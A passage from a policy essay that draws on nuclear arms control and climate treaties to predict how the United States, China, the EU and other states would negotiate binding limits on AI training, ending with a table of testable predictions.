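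Fauchet's example supports limits on use better than limits on development. In the four decades after 1945, nuclear states built tens of thousands of warheads without using one in war, and fear of retaliation may explain their restraint better than any treaty does. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a stronger precedent because it required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles and admit each other's inspectors. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so the side with more gave up more to reach the same limit of zero. An AI cap below the current frontier would likewise require the United States to give up more than other states.

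Arms control agreements have also failed. The United States left the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Missiles are easier to give up than computing power because they have no civilian use. Even so, arms control is the better guide to a bargain between the United States and China, whose main concerns would be relative strength and cheating. Climate negotiations offer more guidance on the other countries, most of which would bargain over access, lost sales and payment.

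### Predictions that could fail

The climate record and these differences support five predictions about binding limits on AI training.

| Prediction | Reason | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States will accept no limit unless China's begins on the same day. | the Senate's condition in 1997, and fear of losing the lead | it accepts a limit that exempts China or binds it later |
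| China will accept no limit while the United States keeps its current controls on selling it advanced chips. | its response to Amodei's essay | it signs with those controls unchanged |
| The EU will set no ceiling on training in Europe before the end of 2028 unless the United States has accepted one. | its plans to expand computing | it adopts a ceiling first |
| Within a year of the start of formal talks on a worldwide cap, a chip exporter or Gulf state will ask for compensation or an exemption. | the oil exporters' claims | none of the five named in the first table does so |
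| If the United States and China ratify a treaty that denies chips to outsiders, at least 100 other states will ratify within two years. | the behaviour of EU candidates and trading partners over Kyoto | fewer than 100 do so |

The first two predictions allow for a bargain in which the United States relaxes its chip controls on the same day that China accepts a limit. They would be wrong if either government settled for less. The fifth prediction is only about membership, since most of those 100 states would have no frontier training to stop.
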